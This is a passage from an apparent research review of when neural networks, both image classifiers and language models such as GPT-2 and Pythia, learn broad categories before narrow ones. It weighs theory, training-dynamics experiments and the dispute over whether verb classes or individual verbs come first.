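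They also study categories hidden in random noise, where a category's strength grows with the square root of (number of items × number of distinctive properties). A category of 40 items with 400 distinctive properties is as strong as one of 400 items with 40, if the properties are equally reliable. Broad categories have an advantage because they cover more items, but narrow categories can make up for this with more distinctive properties.

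### From tables of properties to text

A language model learns from text, not from a table of properties, so the argument applies to it only if the statistics of text also make broad distinctions stronger than narrow ones.

Nava and Wyart show one way this could happen. They compare how often two words appear near each other with how often they would do so by chance. If P(i, j) is the probability of the pair, and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of the two words, the measure is:

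M(i, j) = 2 × [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] ÷ [P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

M is zero when two words appear together exactly as often as they would by chance, and it can't exceed 2. Nava and Wyart assume that M is always positive, depends only on how many steps separate the words in the WordNet tree, and falls with every step. They also assume that the tree branches evenly, and they ignore random variation between pairs. In English Wikipedia, average M fell by about 70% per step.

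From these assumptions they prove the broad-to-narrow ordering. The strongest component of a broad split is always at least as strong as that of any split further down.

For a hierarchy of seven words (organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish), their fitted curve for Wikipedia gives the strongest plant–animal component an eigenvalue of 2.71 and the bird–fish and flower–tree components eigenvalues of 1.80. But a weaker plant–animal component, which contrasts the higher words in the hierarchy with the lower ones, has an eigenvalue of only 1.20. So the theorem doesn't put every component of the broad split ahead of those of the narrow ones.

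Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on vectors in the style of word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector based on its neighbours in text. They sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words below each of 21 root words. The leading components of the vectors matched the theory much better than they did with the words shuffled. The output vectors of Gemma 2B also matched well. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, but still better than for shuffled words. The tests left out words with several common meanings, so it's unclear how well the result would hold for ordinary vocabulary.

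This analysis describes word vectors after training. It also predicts how long each component takes to learn if we train the vectors by gradient descent to reproduce M, with squared error and small starting weights. Each component then follows the same equation as before, with its eigenvalue in place of s. In the seven-word example, the plant–animal component would take about two-thirds as long to learn as the bird–fish one. Nava and Wyart did not examine training checkpoints, and they describe the training dynamics of transformers (the architecture behind current language models) as an open problem for this theory.

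### Next-token prediction

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, study a setting closer to how language models are trained. They start with a table with a row for each word and a column for each context (the text before the next word). An entry is 1 if the word follows that context anywhere in the training data and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average from its entries and split the table into modes.

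The analysis assumes that training can adjust the vector for each context separately, which makes the mathematics manageable. A real transformer computes these vectors with shared weights, so learning about one context also changes the vectors for others. With this simplification and a squared-error loss, the problem becomes the one Saxe and colleagues solved. In the limit of very small starting weights, the network learns each mode suddenly, at a time inversely proportional to that mode's singular value.

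There is no matching formula for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. In simulations with cross-entropy, the modes that ended up strongest also began to grow earliest.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences such as "The organism that has green leaves is" followed by the name of an organism. Within 20 epochs (passes through the data), the model recognised the sentences that any of the eight animals could complete, and those that any plant could complete. It learned finer classes, such as organisms that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200. This shows a nonlinear network learning broad categories before narrow ones during training, although the data set is tiny and its categories are very neat.

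Their most useful experiment for separating strength from breadth involves no natural categories. They trained an image classifier on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. The theory gives these relative strengths:

| Distinction | Singular value |
|---|---|
| Between the two frequent digits | 3.16 |
| Frequent digits against rare digits | 2.35 |
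| Between the two rare digits | 1 |

The split between frequent and rare digits is the broadest, since it divides all four, but it isn't the strongest. The classifier could tell the frequent digits apart by step 13, while it still misclassified the rare ones. By step 55 it confused only the two rare digits with each other, and by step 60 it made no errors. The classifier learned the splits in order of strength rather than breadth. This was a single small demonstration, but it suggests that a language model could learn a fine distinction between common things before a broad one that involves rare things.

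Zhao and Thrampoulidis then showed that making the modes equally strong removes the order. In a model with squared error, they gave less weight to examples from frequent classes, so that every mode had the same singular value, and the model learned all the modes at the same time. This is better evidence that strength causes the order than a correlation would be, although the model was simplified.

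### An order of strength is not an order in time

One can't infer the order of learning from a finished model. After enough training, the single-layer network computes the same function as the two-layer network, with the same modes and singular values, but only the two-layer network learned the strong modes well before the weak ones.

This limits Zhao and Thrampoulidis's claim about grammar. They analysed 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Words with positive values on both of the strongest modes were mostly verbs. The third mode split these verbs into past and present tense, and the fifth separated "-ing" forms from other present-tense verbs. They take this as support for the hypothesis that language models learn to tell verbs from other words before they learn tense.

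The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence only ranks the categories by their strength in the data. The researchers didn't measure when a model learned to distinguish verbs or tenses during training. Identifying the categories also took some interpretation, because single modes from these stories rarely had a clear meaning. The categories appeared only when the researchers combined several modes and looked at the resulting words.

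A model may also never learn a weak mode. If its vectors have fewer dimensions than the data have modes, it can't represent every mode. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suspect that such a model keeps the strongest ones, and a small simulation with three dimensions was consistent with this. Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions for a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a narrow distinction missing at one checkpoint may never appear.

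## Do trained networks learn broad categories first?

Image classifiers learn broad categories well before narrow ones. Language models also form nested categories, but the main studies either examined the hierarchy only once it was complete or used too few checkpoints to show which level came first.

### Image classifiers

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, tracked which classes a network confuses as it trains. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. After one epoch, the confusions already clustered into large groups such as natural objects and artifacts. In the second epoch, these groups became more distinct and smaller groups emerged inside them. But they judged this mainly from pictures of one network's confusions, so it is hard to say how large the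 effect was.

Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, measured this in four networks trained on the same 1,000 classes: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, MobileNet-V3 and the transformer ViT-B/16. A hypernym is a broader term, as "animal" is for "dog". The networks received no broad labels. The researchers converted each answer into its superclass in WordNet, so a network that mistakes a terrier for a spaniel gets the class wrong but the superclass right. Of the 1,000 classes, 522 are artifacts, 398 are animals and 80 are other things.

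Superclass accuracy can't be lower than class accuracy, because every correct class also gives the correct superclass. Chance also raises it. With superclasses of these sizes, random guesses would be right about 44% of the time (0.522² + 0.398² + 0.08²). A network that had learned nothing would therefore have almost half of its final superclass accuracy, so high superclass accuracy early in training is weak evidence that networks learn broad categories first.

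For a fair comparison, Malashin and colleagues also sorted the 1,000 classes at random into three groups of the same sizes. If A is the accuracy on classes and B is the chance level of 44%, the expected accuracy on random groups is:

A + (1 − A) × B

The first term covers images that the network classifies correctly, and the second covers mistakes that still land in the right group. ResNet-50 finished with 79% accuracy on classes, so the formula predicts 88% on random groups, close to the measured 87.6%. On the real superclasses, the network scored 97.7%, so 89% of its mistakes stayed within the right superclass, compared with 41% for the random groups.

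The formula also equals B + A × (1 − B), so accuracy on random groups rises with accuracy on individual classes, but includes the same help from guessing that the superclasses get. Any lead the real superclasses have over the random groups must therefore come from which classes the network confuses.

In 200 epochs of training, ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on the real superclasses after 6 epochs and on the random ones after 64. Chance accuracy is so high for both groupings that 95% of the best accuracy is only about 90% of the improvement over chance. In all four networks, accuracy relative to its final value rose faster in the early epochs for superclasses than for random groups or single classes.

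Malashin and colleagues repeated the comparison with animal photographs only, dividing the animals into more and more groups. These are the epochs that ResNet-50 needed to reach the 95% mark:

| Number of groups | WordNet groups | Random groups | Random ÷ WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 46 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 12 | 96 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 13 | 105 | 8.1 |
| 7 | 20 | 109 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 25 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 18 | 48 | 114 | 2.4 |

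The network learned finer divisions later. With two to four groups, random groups took about eight times as long to learn as WordNet ones, but with 18 groups they took only 2.4 times as long. The researchers had merged some WordNet categories by hand to balance their sizes, but this doesn't explain why the network learned the WordNet groups faster. ResNet-50 needed 31 epochs to learn 72 unbalanced superclasses taken directly from one level of WordNet, compared with 114 for random groups.

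This is strong evidence of an order in time, because it covers many epochs of training and uses a relative threshold, which doesn't favour broad categories merely because they end up with higher accuracy. But the order is in when each level nears its final accuracy. Superclass accuracy kept rising slowly until the end of training, and after the first 10 to 20 epochs, the remaining errors shrank at similar relative rates for superclasses and classes. So the network starts learning to tell dog breeds apart before it has finished learning to separate animals from artifacts.

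The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of breadth and strength. Animals share many visible features that artifacts lack, while a random group of classes has little in common. The result fits the theory that networks learn strong patterns first, but we would see the same result if breadth itself mattered.

The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in which each superclass has only five classes. Malashin and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 classes. Superclass accuracy again led early in training. However, BERT had probably learned much about people, places and companies during pretraining, so this experiment shows how quickly a model learns to apply labels but gives little evidence about when the categories first formed.

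### Early layers and blurry pictures

Broad categories may come first only because the early layers of a network settle first, an explanation that Alsallakh and colleagues favoured. In AlexNet, the early layers changed little after the first two epochs, and classifiers trained on their activations separated broad groups almost as well as the network's output did.

Malashin and colleagues found otherwise in newer networks. Probes on four successive stages of ResNet-18 identified the superclass with accuracies of 73%, 80%, 88% and 95.5%. Always answering "artifact" would score about 52%, so the first stage holds some of the information but far from all of it. The two studies used different networks and different scores, so both findings could be correct for the networks tested. Still, early layers can't be the whole explanation if later ones contribute this much.

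Malashin and colleagues tested another idea, that networks learn coarse visual detail before fine detail and that a blurry outline is enough to recognise an animal. They blurred the photographs and compared an early checkpoint with a late one. The early checkpoint did not rely more on coarse detail than the late one, either for superclasses or for classes.

### A hierarchy can fade

Malashin and colleagues also compared the distances between classes in a network's activations with the number of steps between them in WordNet. In the top layers of ResNet-50, the correlation rose steeply during the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined.

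A possible reason is neural collapse, which happens when a classifier fits its training images almost perfectly. The activations for all images of one class converge towards a single point, and the points for different classes move towards equal distances from one another. If the point for dogs is as far from the point for cats as from the point for trucks, the distances no longer contain a hierarchy. Malashin and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-152, to nearly 100% accuracy on its training images, and it collapsed only partially. The hierarchy weakened but was still visible in the class averages at the final epoch.

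*Structure Before Collapse* (2026) describes the same sequence in models that predict the next token of an invented language. The correct token depended on a colour and a shape, but the models saw only variants such as "dark red" and "light red", never "red" itself. Their activations first grouped the inputs by colour and shape, and later moved to the equally spaced arrangement.

If a measure of hierarchy peaks and then declines during training, a threshold based on its final value will give too early a date for when the network learned the hierarchy, and a study of only the finished network could miss the hierarchy. Language models rarely fit their training text this closely, so the problem is probably smaller for them.

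### An invented taxonomy in language models

This is hard to study with real words because researchers can't control which facts about robins, for example, a model has already read. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses eight entities with made-up names and properties, described in sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly". The entities form a tree, with two groups of four that each split into two pairs. Each level of the tree gives an entity two properties, so members of a pair share six, entities in the same group but different pairs share four, and entities in different groups share two. The text never names the categories, so a model can learn them only from the shared properties.

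Sobotka and colleagues mixed these sentences into 10,000 steps of continued pretraining for Pythia and OLMo 2, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models had 70 million to 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). During the first 5,000 steps, each batch contained 4 invented sequences and 28 ordinary ones, and the invented text made up about 2–4% of the tokens.

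The test borrows from psychology. People who learn that robins have a certain kind of bone will expect sparrows to have it too, but not whales. The researchers taught the model a new property, P, for one member of a pair and withheld it from the other member, the target. Each of the six entities outside the pair had a control property of its own. A model that uses the categories should consider P more likely for the target than the six controls. The induction advantage measures this preference:

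induction advantage = log p(P | target) − average of log p(control | target) over the six controls

The researchers then averaged the result over 12 sentence templates, 10 of which never appeared in training. If a model gave P a probability of 2% and each control 0.5%, the advantage would be the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. An advantage of zero means no preference for the target's own category. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used property phrases that began with the same verb and scored endings with the same number of tokens.

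Pythia-160M and OLMo 2 1B came to assign the highest probability to the facts they had been trained on, followed by P for the target, and then the controls. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, the gap between P and the controls disappeared. The shared properties had therefore helped determine how far the models generalized a new fact.

Sobotka and colleagues also tried to rebuild the tree from the activations for the eight names. The result matched the true tree perfectly in OLMo 2 1B and came close in Pythia-160M. Neither model's activations gave the right tree before the invented text was added. The clustering method always produces two groups of four, each with two pairs, so the tree's shape was guaranteed to be right. But there are 315 ways to arrange eight names in that shape, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck.

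### Did the upper levels form first?

*Latent Taxonomies* doesn't show whether trained networks learn broad categories first. Sobotka and colleagues rebuilt the tree only before and after injecting the invented text, so they recovered only the finished tree.

The study tracked the similarity of activations during training and found that entities sharing a deeper category were more similar on average. This confirms one part of Saxe and colleagues' theory, but it isn't evidence about which level formed first, because members of a pair will be more similar than distant entities in any completed tree. The study doesn't report when each level separated.

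The induction advantage doesn't show when a model begins to distinguish the larger groups either, because it averages over six controls, two from the target's own group of four and four from the other group. Comparing the target with each set separately could show this.

This setup could test a prediction of Saxe and colleagues' theory. If we count only the shared properties, the split between the two groups of four has an eigenvalue of 12, and the splits between pairs have an eigenvalue of 4. The theory therefore predicts that the broad split takes about 58% as long to learn as the splits between pairs. Sobotka and colleagues evaluated their models every 10 steps, which should be often enough to detect that difference.

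Broad categories may not be easier for a language model. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) found that finished models which combine images with text generalised better to lower-level categories than to higher-level ones. The paper mentions the hypothesis that the relationship between two categories grows stronger the more often a learner sees one treated as a member of the other. The finding weakens the case for inferring the order of learning from how easy a category seems, but it isn't evidence that models learn narrower categories first, because the models had already finished training.

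For language, the most direct evidence that networks learn broad categories first still comes from the small transformer that Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained on descriptions of organisms.

### Earlier training and model size

Sobotka and colleagues also varied how much ordinary pretraining came before the invented taxonomy. They started from checkpoints of Pythia-160M (steps 0 to 143,000) and OLMo 2 1B (steps 0 to 1.9 million). With a few exceptions, later checkpoints gave a larger induction advantage. Within each model, the learning rate was the same for every checkpoint, so it can't explain the trend. A model with more language pretraining seems better at learning a new set of categories, although the experiment doesn't show which part of its earlier learning helps.

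Increasing model size had the opposite effect. On the same invented data, the induction advantage fell as Pythia models grew from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and as OLMo 2 models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion. The trend was clearest between the smallest and largest models.

Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model has little need for categories because it can memorise each fact so quickly, while a small model can't store every fact separately in the same time and so does better to learn what the entities have in common. The larger Pythia models did memorise faster and had a smaller advantage during the first 1,000 steps. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that faster memorisation caused the smaller advantage. Each model also kept the learning rate from its original training run, so size may not have been the only difference between them.

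Results from other tasks offer some support. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports that small transformers extended arithmetic rules to new cases, while larger ones tended to memorise. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026), three small models at first improved on both seen and unseen combinations. The larger models then increasingly favoured combinations from their training data at the expense of new ones. If the same happens with taxonomies, the size effect could depend on when one measures it.

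Size can also help a network learn rare and complex tasks. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, added new tasks to the pretraining of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones. In a simplified version, the researchers withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time. Small networks learned a little of it at each exposure, then forgot it while training on common tasks. Large networks retained more of it and built on that at the next exposure.

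The two findings may apply to different amounts of exposure. Sobotka and colleagues put the invented facts in every batch because, in early trials with sparser exposure, their models failed to learn even the facts. With sparser exposure, only a large model might retain enough to form the categories. *Structure Before Collapse* also found that its largest models were best at grouping inputs by colour and shape early in training. So *Latent Taxonomies* shows that larger models can generalise less along a small taxonomy they are constantly trained on, but not that they are worse at hierarchies in general.

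### Categories need continued support

When training on the invented text stopped at step 5,000, both the memorised facts and the induction advantage decayed within a few hundred steps. An emergence time therefore marks when a category first appears, but the category may not last. Ordinary categories such as "animal" are more likely to last, because normal text keeps providing evidence for them.

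A second experiment replaced the taxonomy with one that put the same names into different groups. The models gradually lost the old grouping, but it still interfered with learning the new one, which they learned less well than models that had never seen the old grouping. Examples in a prompt took effect much faster. After a handful of them, Pythia-1B and OLMo 2 1B generalised according to the grouping in the prompt, even when it contradicted the one from training.

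These experiments used a small, perfectly regular tree and an unusually high share of invented facts. Sobotka and colleagues repeated the basic test on Pythia-160M with the original batch size, which cut the invented share to about 0.1% of tokens. The model still favoured P over the controls, but the preference took longer to appear.

### Pythia's own categories

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, looked for categories that Pythia had learned from ordinary text. For each concept, they identified "expert neurons", whose activation alone helps to distinguish sentences about the concept from other sentences. They then calculated what percentage of the expert neurons shared by cat, dog, cheetah and horse are also experts for "animal". They did the same for nine other categories, including vehicles, furniture and colours.

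Averaging their results for Pythia-12B over the ten categories gives:

| Training step | Average overlap | Lowest and highest category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0% and 1% |
| 512 | 5% | 0% and 33% |
| 4,000 | 60% | 16% and 80% |
| 143,000 | 58% | 32% and 76% |

At the last step, pairing a category with random words gave overlaps below 10%, so chance alone doesn't explain the result. Fedzechkina and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy becomes stable around step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training. The table supports this for the average, but the figure for animals later fell from 63% to 42%, and the figure for occupations rose from 16% to 32%. The expert neurons also kept changing, with little overlap between successive checkpoints before step 36,000.

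Step 4,000 is also only an upper limit. Most of the rise happened between steps 512 and 4,000, and these results can't narrow that range. They can't show which level came first either, because each category has just two levels and the measure needs both. An overlap near zero at step 512 could mean that the model lacks "animal", that it lacks something shared by the four animals, or that it has both but hasn't connected them.

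Model size made little difference. The final averages were 67% for Pythia-70M, 64% for Pythia-1B and 58% for Pythia-12B. The figures for Pythia-70M are noisy because it has so few expert neurons. These results are compatible with *Latent Taxonomies*, because recognising a familiar category is a different test from extending a new fact within one.

He and colleagues timed category learning more precisely by training probes to detect 35 WordNet categories in the readout weights. In Pythia-160M, all 35 became readable by step 1,000, and 33 made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. By step 1,000, the probe for every category also outperformed probes trained on shuffled labels and on random sets of matched tokens. In Pythia-1B, categories became readable between steps 128 and 2,000, with a median of 512. This range is wide enough that categories could have been learned in order of breadth.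 Comparing the step at which each category became readable with its depth in WordNet would test this directly.

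## Do language models learn word classes before individual words?

A language model's predictions begin to distinguish between classes of verbs no later than between verbs within a class, and slightly earlier in one comparison. But a program that only memorises can produce the same order, so the order alone doesn't show how the model learns. Inside the network, features often respond to single words early in training and to groups of words later.

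### The dispute about children

Researchers disagree about how children learn grammar. Supporters of the abstraction-first account think children form general categories early, such as "verbs of giving", and use them to learn new verbs. They point out that young children can understand a sentence with an unfamiliar verb from its structure, and that they extend patterns too far, as in "you can't happy me". Supporters of the exemplar-first account think children store specific phrases they hear and only gradually notice what they have in common. They point out that young children often use a verb only with the nouns and sentence patterns they have heard it with.

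### Verb classes in GPT-2

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for the same two patterns in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI designed in 2019. They used 450 checkpoints from a training run of 400,000 steps and checked their findings on runs with other random starting weights. They chose four classes of verbs:

| Class | Example verbs | Typical context | The next noun names |
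|---|---|---|---|
| To-dative | give, sell, grant | "gave away free burritos to the" | a recipient |
| Motion | go, walk, flee | "goes to the" | a destination |
| Reciprocal | speak, meet, talk | "refused to speak with the" | the other participant |
| Spray–load | spray, load, smear | "sprayed the table with the" | a substance |

They compared to-dative verbs with motion verbs, and reciprocal verbs with spray–load verbs. The two classes in each pair take the same preposition, so the preposition can't explain a difference in the predictions.

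For each verb, they averaged the model's next-token probabilities over all the sentences with that verb. They then measured how far apart two verbs' averages, P and Q, were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

H is entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens. D is zero when the two verbs lead to identical predictions and about 0.69 when the predictions share no tokens.

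If the average divergence between verbs of the same class rises, the model has begun to treat individual verbs differently. Jian and Manning detected class differences by using a rank test to check whether each verb's divergences from verbs in the other class are consistently larger than those from verbs in its own.

Differences between to-dative and motion verbs appeared about 50 steps before differences among verbs of the same class. By step 300, the two classes were clearly separate. For reciprocal and spray–load verbs, both kinds of difference appeared together. So only one pair provides evidence that classes come strictly first, though individual verbs did not separate before the classes in either pair.

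Jian and Manning also tracked the probabilities of two nouns that are typical recipients, "public" and "family", and two that are typical destinations, "airport" and "scene". The probabilities of "family" with different to-dative verbs rose and fell together for longer than its probabilities with different motion verbs. Differences between verbs of the same class appeared later.

For comparison, Jian and Manning built a baseline that counts which words appear near each verb. As the baseline processed more text, verbs of the same class first moved apart, because each had appeared with a few words of its own, and then moved back together. The classes became distinct only after that. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction that the baseline lacks.

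A second experiment extended the method to two other distinctions. The first was transitivity, which is whether a verb needs an object. "The truck hadn't astounded" needs one, but "The truck hadn't fallen" doesn't. The second involved relative clauses. "The person thinks that Optimus spoke with" needs a noun after it, but "The person that Optimus spoke with" doesn't, because "the person" is already the object of "with".

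In three training runs, the distinctions appeared in the same sequence:

1. Transitivity, before step 100.
2. Verb classes, after step 100.
3. Relative clauses, at a median of step 950 for reciprocal verbs and step 1,900 for to-dative verbs.

Again, class-level differences appeared as soon as any differences did. The model also didn't learn relative clauses for all verbs at once, which suggests that its early generalisations were narrower than a rule of grammar. (The relative-clause sentences initially seemed to separate much earlier, but this was largely because "thinks" appeared in only one of the two types. Using nine different verbs in its place reduced the effect.)

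### How a memoriser can look class-first

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, argue that Jian and Manning's measures can't distinguish the two accounts. They simulated a learner that keeps a separate count for each verb. Nothing it observes about "give" affects what it expects after "sell", and it has no representation of a class. Its estimate of how likely a word is after a given verb is:

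(count of the word after the verb + k) ÷ (n + k × V)

Here n is the number of observations of the verb and V is the number of words in the vocabulary. The constant k has the same effect as adding k imaginary observations of every word. A single real observation changes the estimate a lot if k is small, but a large k keeps the estimate close to uniform until the learner has seen much more.

An example shows why k matters. Suppose V is 1,000, and the learner first sees "give" with "family", "sell" with "public" and "go" with "airport". After 20 observations of each verb, it has seen "give" with "family" 11 times and "public" 9 times, "sell" with "family" 9 times and "public" 11 times, and "go" only with places. After 200 observations of each verb, the proportions are the same. To keep the arithmetic simple, the distance between two verbs here is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability,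 instead of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| Observations per verb | k = 0.01: give–sell | k = 0.01: give–go | k = 1: give–sell | k = 1: give–go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| 200 | 0.095 | 0.952 | 0.017 | 0.167 |

Suppose we count individual verbs as separated once the distance between "give" and "sell" passes 0.01. With k = 0.01, this happens at the first observation, when "give" is no closer to "sell" than to "go", so the learner seems to learn individual verbs before classes. With k = 1, "give" is ten times closer to "sell" than to "go" after 20 observations, but the distance between "give" and "sell" doesn't pass 0.01 until after about 110, so here the learner seems to learn classes first. The data are the same, and the learner has learned nothing about classes in either case.

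The order can flip because the test for classes is relative and can detect even a tiny difference if it is consistent, while the test for individual verbs is absolute and requires the difference to reach a certain size.

Houghton and Kapatsinski ran the full version with 71 verbs, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the rank test, under 108 combinations of settings. These settings controlled, for example, how many preferred words the verbs of a class shared. The results depended strongly on k:

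| k | Class first | Individual verbs first | Tie | Neither detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 17% | 2% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 10% | 3% |

In the limit of very large k, where chance no longer affects the estimates, models learned the word class before individual words in 85% of runs. Most of the exceptions involved classes whose verbs had little in common.

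Jian and Manning's counting baseline used k = 0.5, which is at the transition in this table. When Houghton and Kapatsinski made some verbs much more common than others, as in real text, the transition moved to between k = 3 and k = 5. That would put the baseline on the item-first side, where Jian and Manning found it. The match is only rough, because the simulated vocabulary is far smaller than GPT-2's. But it suggests that the baseline looked item-first because of its smoothing, and that another memoriser might not have looked that way.

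The simulations may not reproduce the original comparison exactly, because they treat individual verbs as separated once the average divergence exceeds 0.01, the threshold Jian and Manning used for dating relative clauses. The asymmetry remains even if the match is inexact, since a rank test can detect differences too small to show up as a rise in an average.

### What the GPT-2 results still support

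The results still rule out a learner whose predictions swing with each new example. Such a learner would have passed through a stage where its predictions differed greatly between individual verbs but not between verb classes, and GPT-2 showed no such stage. But a learner that memorised individual verbs and changed its predictions only slightly with each example could behave the same way.

The later part of the curves is harder to explain with a memoriser. The divergence between to-dative and motion verbs peaked at step 3,000, and the divergence between the other two classes peaked at step 1,000. The divergence between verbs of the same class kept rising until the end of training. In Houghton and Kapatsinski's noise-free memoriser, each verb's estimate moves in a straight line from uniform to its final value, so both kinds of divergence rise until learning is complete. GPT-2 seems to have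 finished separating the classes long before it finished separating their members, as Saxe and colleagues' theory would predict if the class differences are the stronger pattern. Houghton and Kapatsinski tested only the onsets, so we can't tell from their simulations whether some other memoriser could produce the later part of the curves.

The sequence from transitivity to relative clauses also still holds, because it comes from comparing one distinction with another and doesn't depend on separating classes from items. Its cause is less clear. Jian and Manning acknowledge that models could learn a construction first because it is more common in the text rather than because it is simpler.

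### Does evidence about one word affect another?

A better test for memorisation is whether what a model learns about one item changes its predictions for another. Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on an artificial language in which every string has three tokens: one of 110 new tokens, then X or Y, then A or B. The second token makes A more or less likely, and each first token shifts the odds by its own amount.

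After one epoch, the model's predictions depended on whether the second token was X or Y but hardly at all on the first token. By epoch 20, they also depended on the first token. Predictions for rare first tokens stayed closer to the average for their group. The simulated memoriser also adjusts its estimates for rare items, but towards a uniform distribution rather than the group average.

The model matched the true probabilities best at epoch 11. After that, it relied too much on the few examples it had of each rare context. The group still had some influence at epoch 50.

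This is good evidence that GPT-2 doesn't only memorise. But the task is easier than learning verb classes, because X or Y appears directly before the prediction and labels the group. Ordinary text doesn't label "give" and "sell" as members of one class. Sobotka and colleagues' invented taxonomy is closer to learning verb classes, because their models generalised between related entities without seeing any category names.

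Houghton and Kapatsinski don't accept that such pooling shows abstraction. A network stores information about "give" and "sell" in the same weights, so two similar words will influence each other even if nothing in the network represents the class. They add that the dispute may be badly posed for networks, because part of what a model learns about "give" is which nouns follow it, and most of those nouns also follow "sell".

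### Features that start with single tokens

The two crosscoder studies look inside the model. Bayazit and colleagues examined the features that mattered most for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000. They labelled each feature by reading the text that activated it most:

| Feature responds to | Share of its effect at 1 billion | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
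|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ists" | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| The singular noun "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns for people ("students", "bloggers") | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Nouns formed from verbs ("reactions") | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The general trend was from single tokens to grammatical groups, and it continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off. OLMo 1B showed a similar trend over a longer period. The trend wasn't uniform, since the "woman" feature regained some of its importance by the end.

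In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, many early features were specific to one language. For example, after 6 billion tokens, one feature detected the main verb only in English. By 341 billion tokens, the languages shared more of their important features, especially the languages written in the Latin alphabet. Much of the overlap between Hindi and the other languages came from punctuation.

These labels involve judgement, and Bayazit and colleagues could not interpret many of the early features. If some of those features encode a class in a way people don't recognise, the early stage would look more item-based than it is.

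Ge and colleagues provide a broader but weaker test. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, to rate 100 features of Pythia-160M from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme across diverse contexts). Words of the same class scored 2. More complex features tended to peak later in training, with a correlation of 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing. The correlation covers the whole scale, so it doesn't isolate the step from words to word classes.

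Their results for individual features are mixed. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the earliest features that contributed to agreement responded to plural nouns, which are already a class. Features for the phrase after the noun came later. In Pythia-6.9B, features that depend on the previous token appeared mostly between training steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that recognise a repeated sequence or depend on the wider context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

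Ge and colleagues also found that some features exist before training. These features weaken suddenly around step 128, recover, and then gradually fade, while most of the others start to form around step 1,000. In the first two layers, most features are present from the start, which fits with early layers responding mostly to single tokens. Some early word detectors may therefore have existed before training, rather than being the first things the model learned.

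### How both patterns can be true

A feature can respond to one word and still have the same effect on the output as features for similar words. Suppose that one feature detects "woman", another detects "man", and both make "is" more likely than "are". Judging by its predictions, the model treats singular nouns alike, but a researcher who looks at what activates each feature will see two detectors for single words. If a single feature for singular nouns later replaces both, the researcher will see an abstraction emerge, even though the predictions may not change. This could explain why Bayazit and colleagues' features kept changing after accuracy had levelled off.

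Before training, each token has its own random vector, so "give" and "sell" already have different activations, but they lead to nearly the same predictions. Houghton and Kapatsinski confirmed this at the first checkpoint of a small model, where the distances between verbs were tiny and were the same within a class as between classes. The model therefore has to learn to make different predictions for different words, and it is likely to learn the strongest shared patterns first.

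The readout may add to this effect. He and colleagues describe how each training example pulls the correct token's row towards the current activations and pushes the other rows away, so that the rows of many tokens drift in shared directions. Moving the activations along one of these directions then raises or lowers the scores of many tokens together. In Pythia-1B, agreement depended mostly on a few such directions. When He and colleagues applied a reconstruction of the final readout to activations from step 1,000, it gave the right verb form 90% of the time. Removing eight features cut this to 49%, while keeping only those eight gave 94%.

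Class structure also appears early in the vectors that a model assigns to its input words, not only in its outputs. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, compared the distances between these vectors with groupings by part of speech and by verb class. In Pythia-12B, the match peaked about 15% of the way through training and then declined slightly. The vectors kept changing after that, and the pairs that drew closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals.

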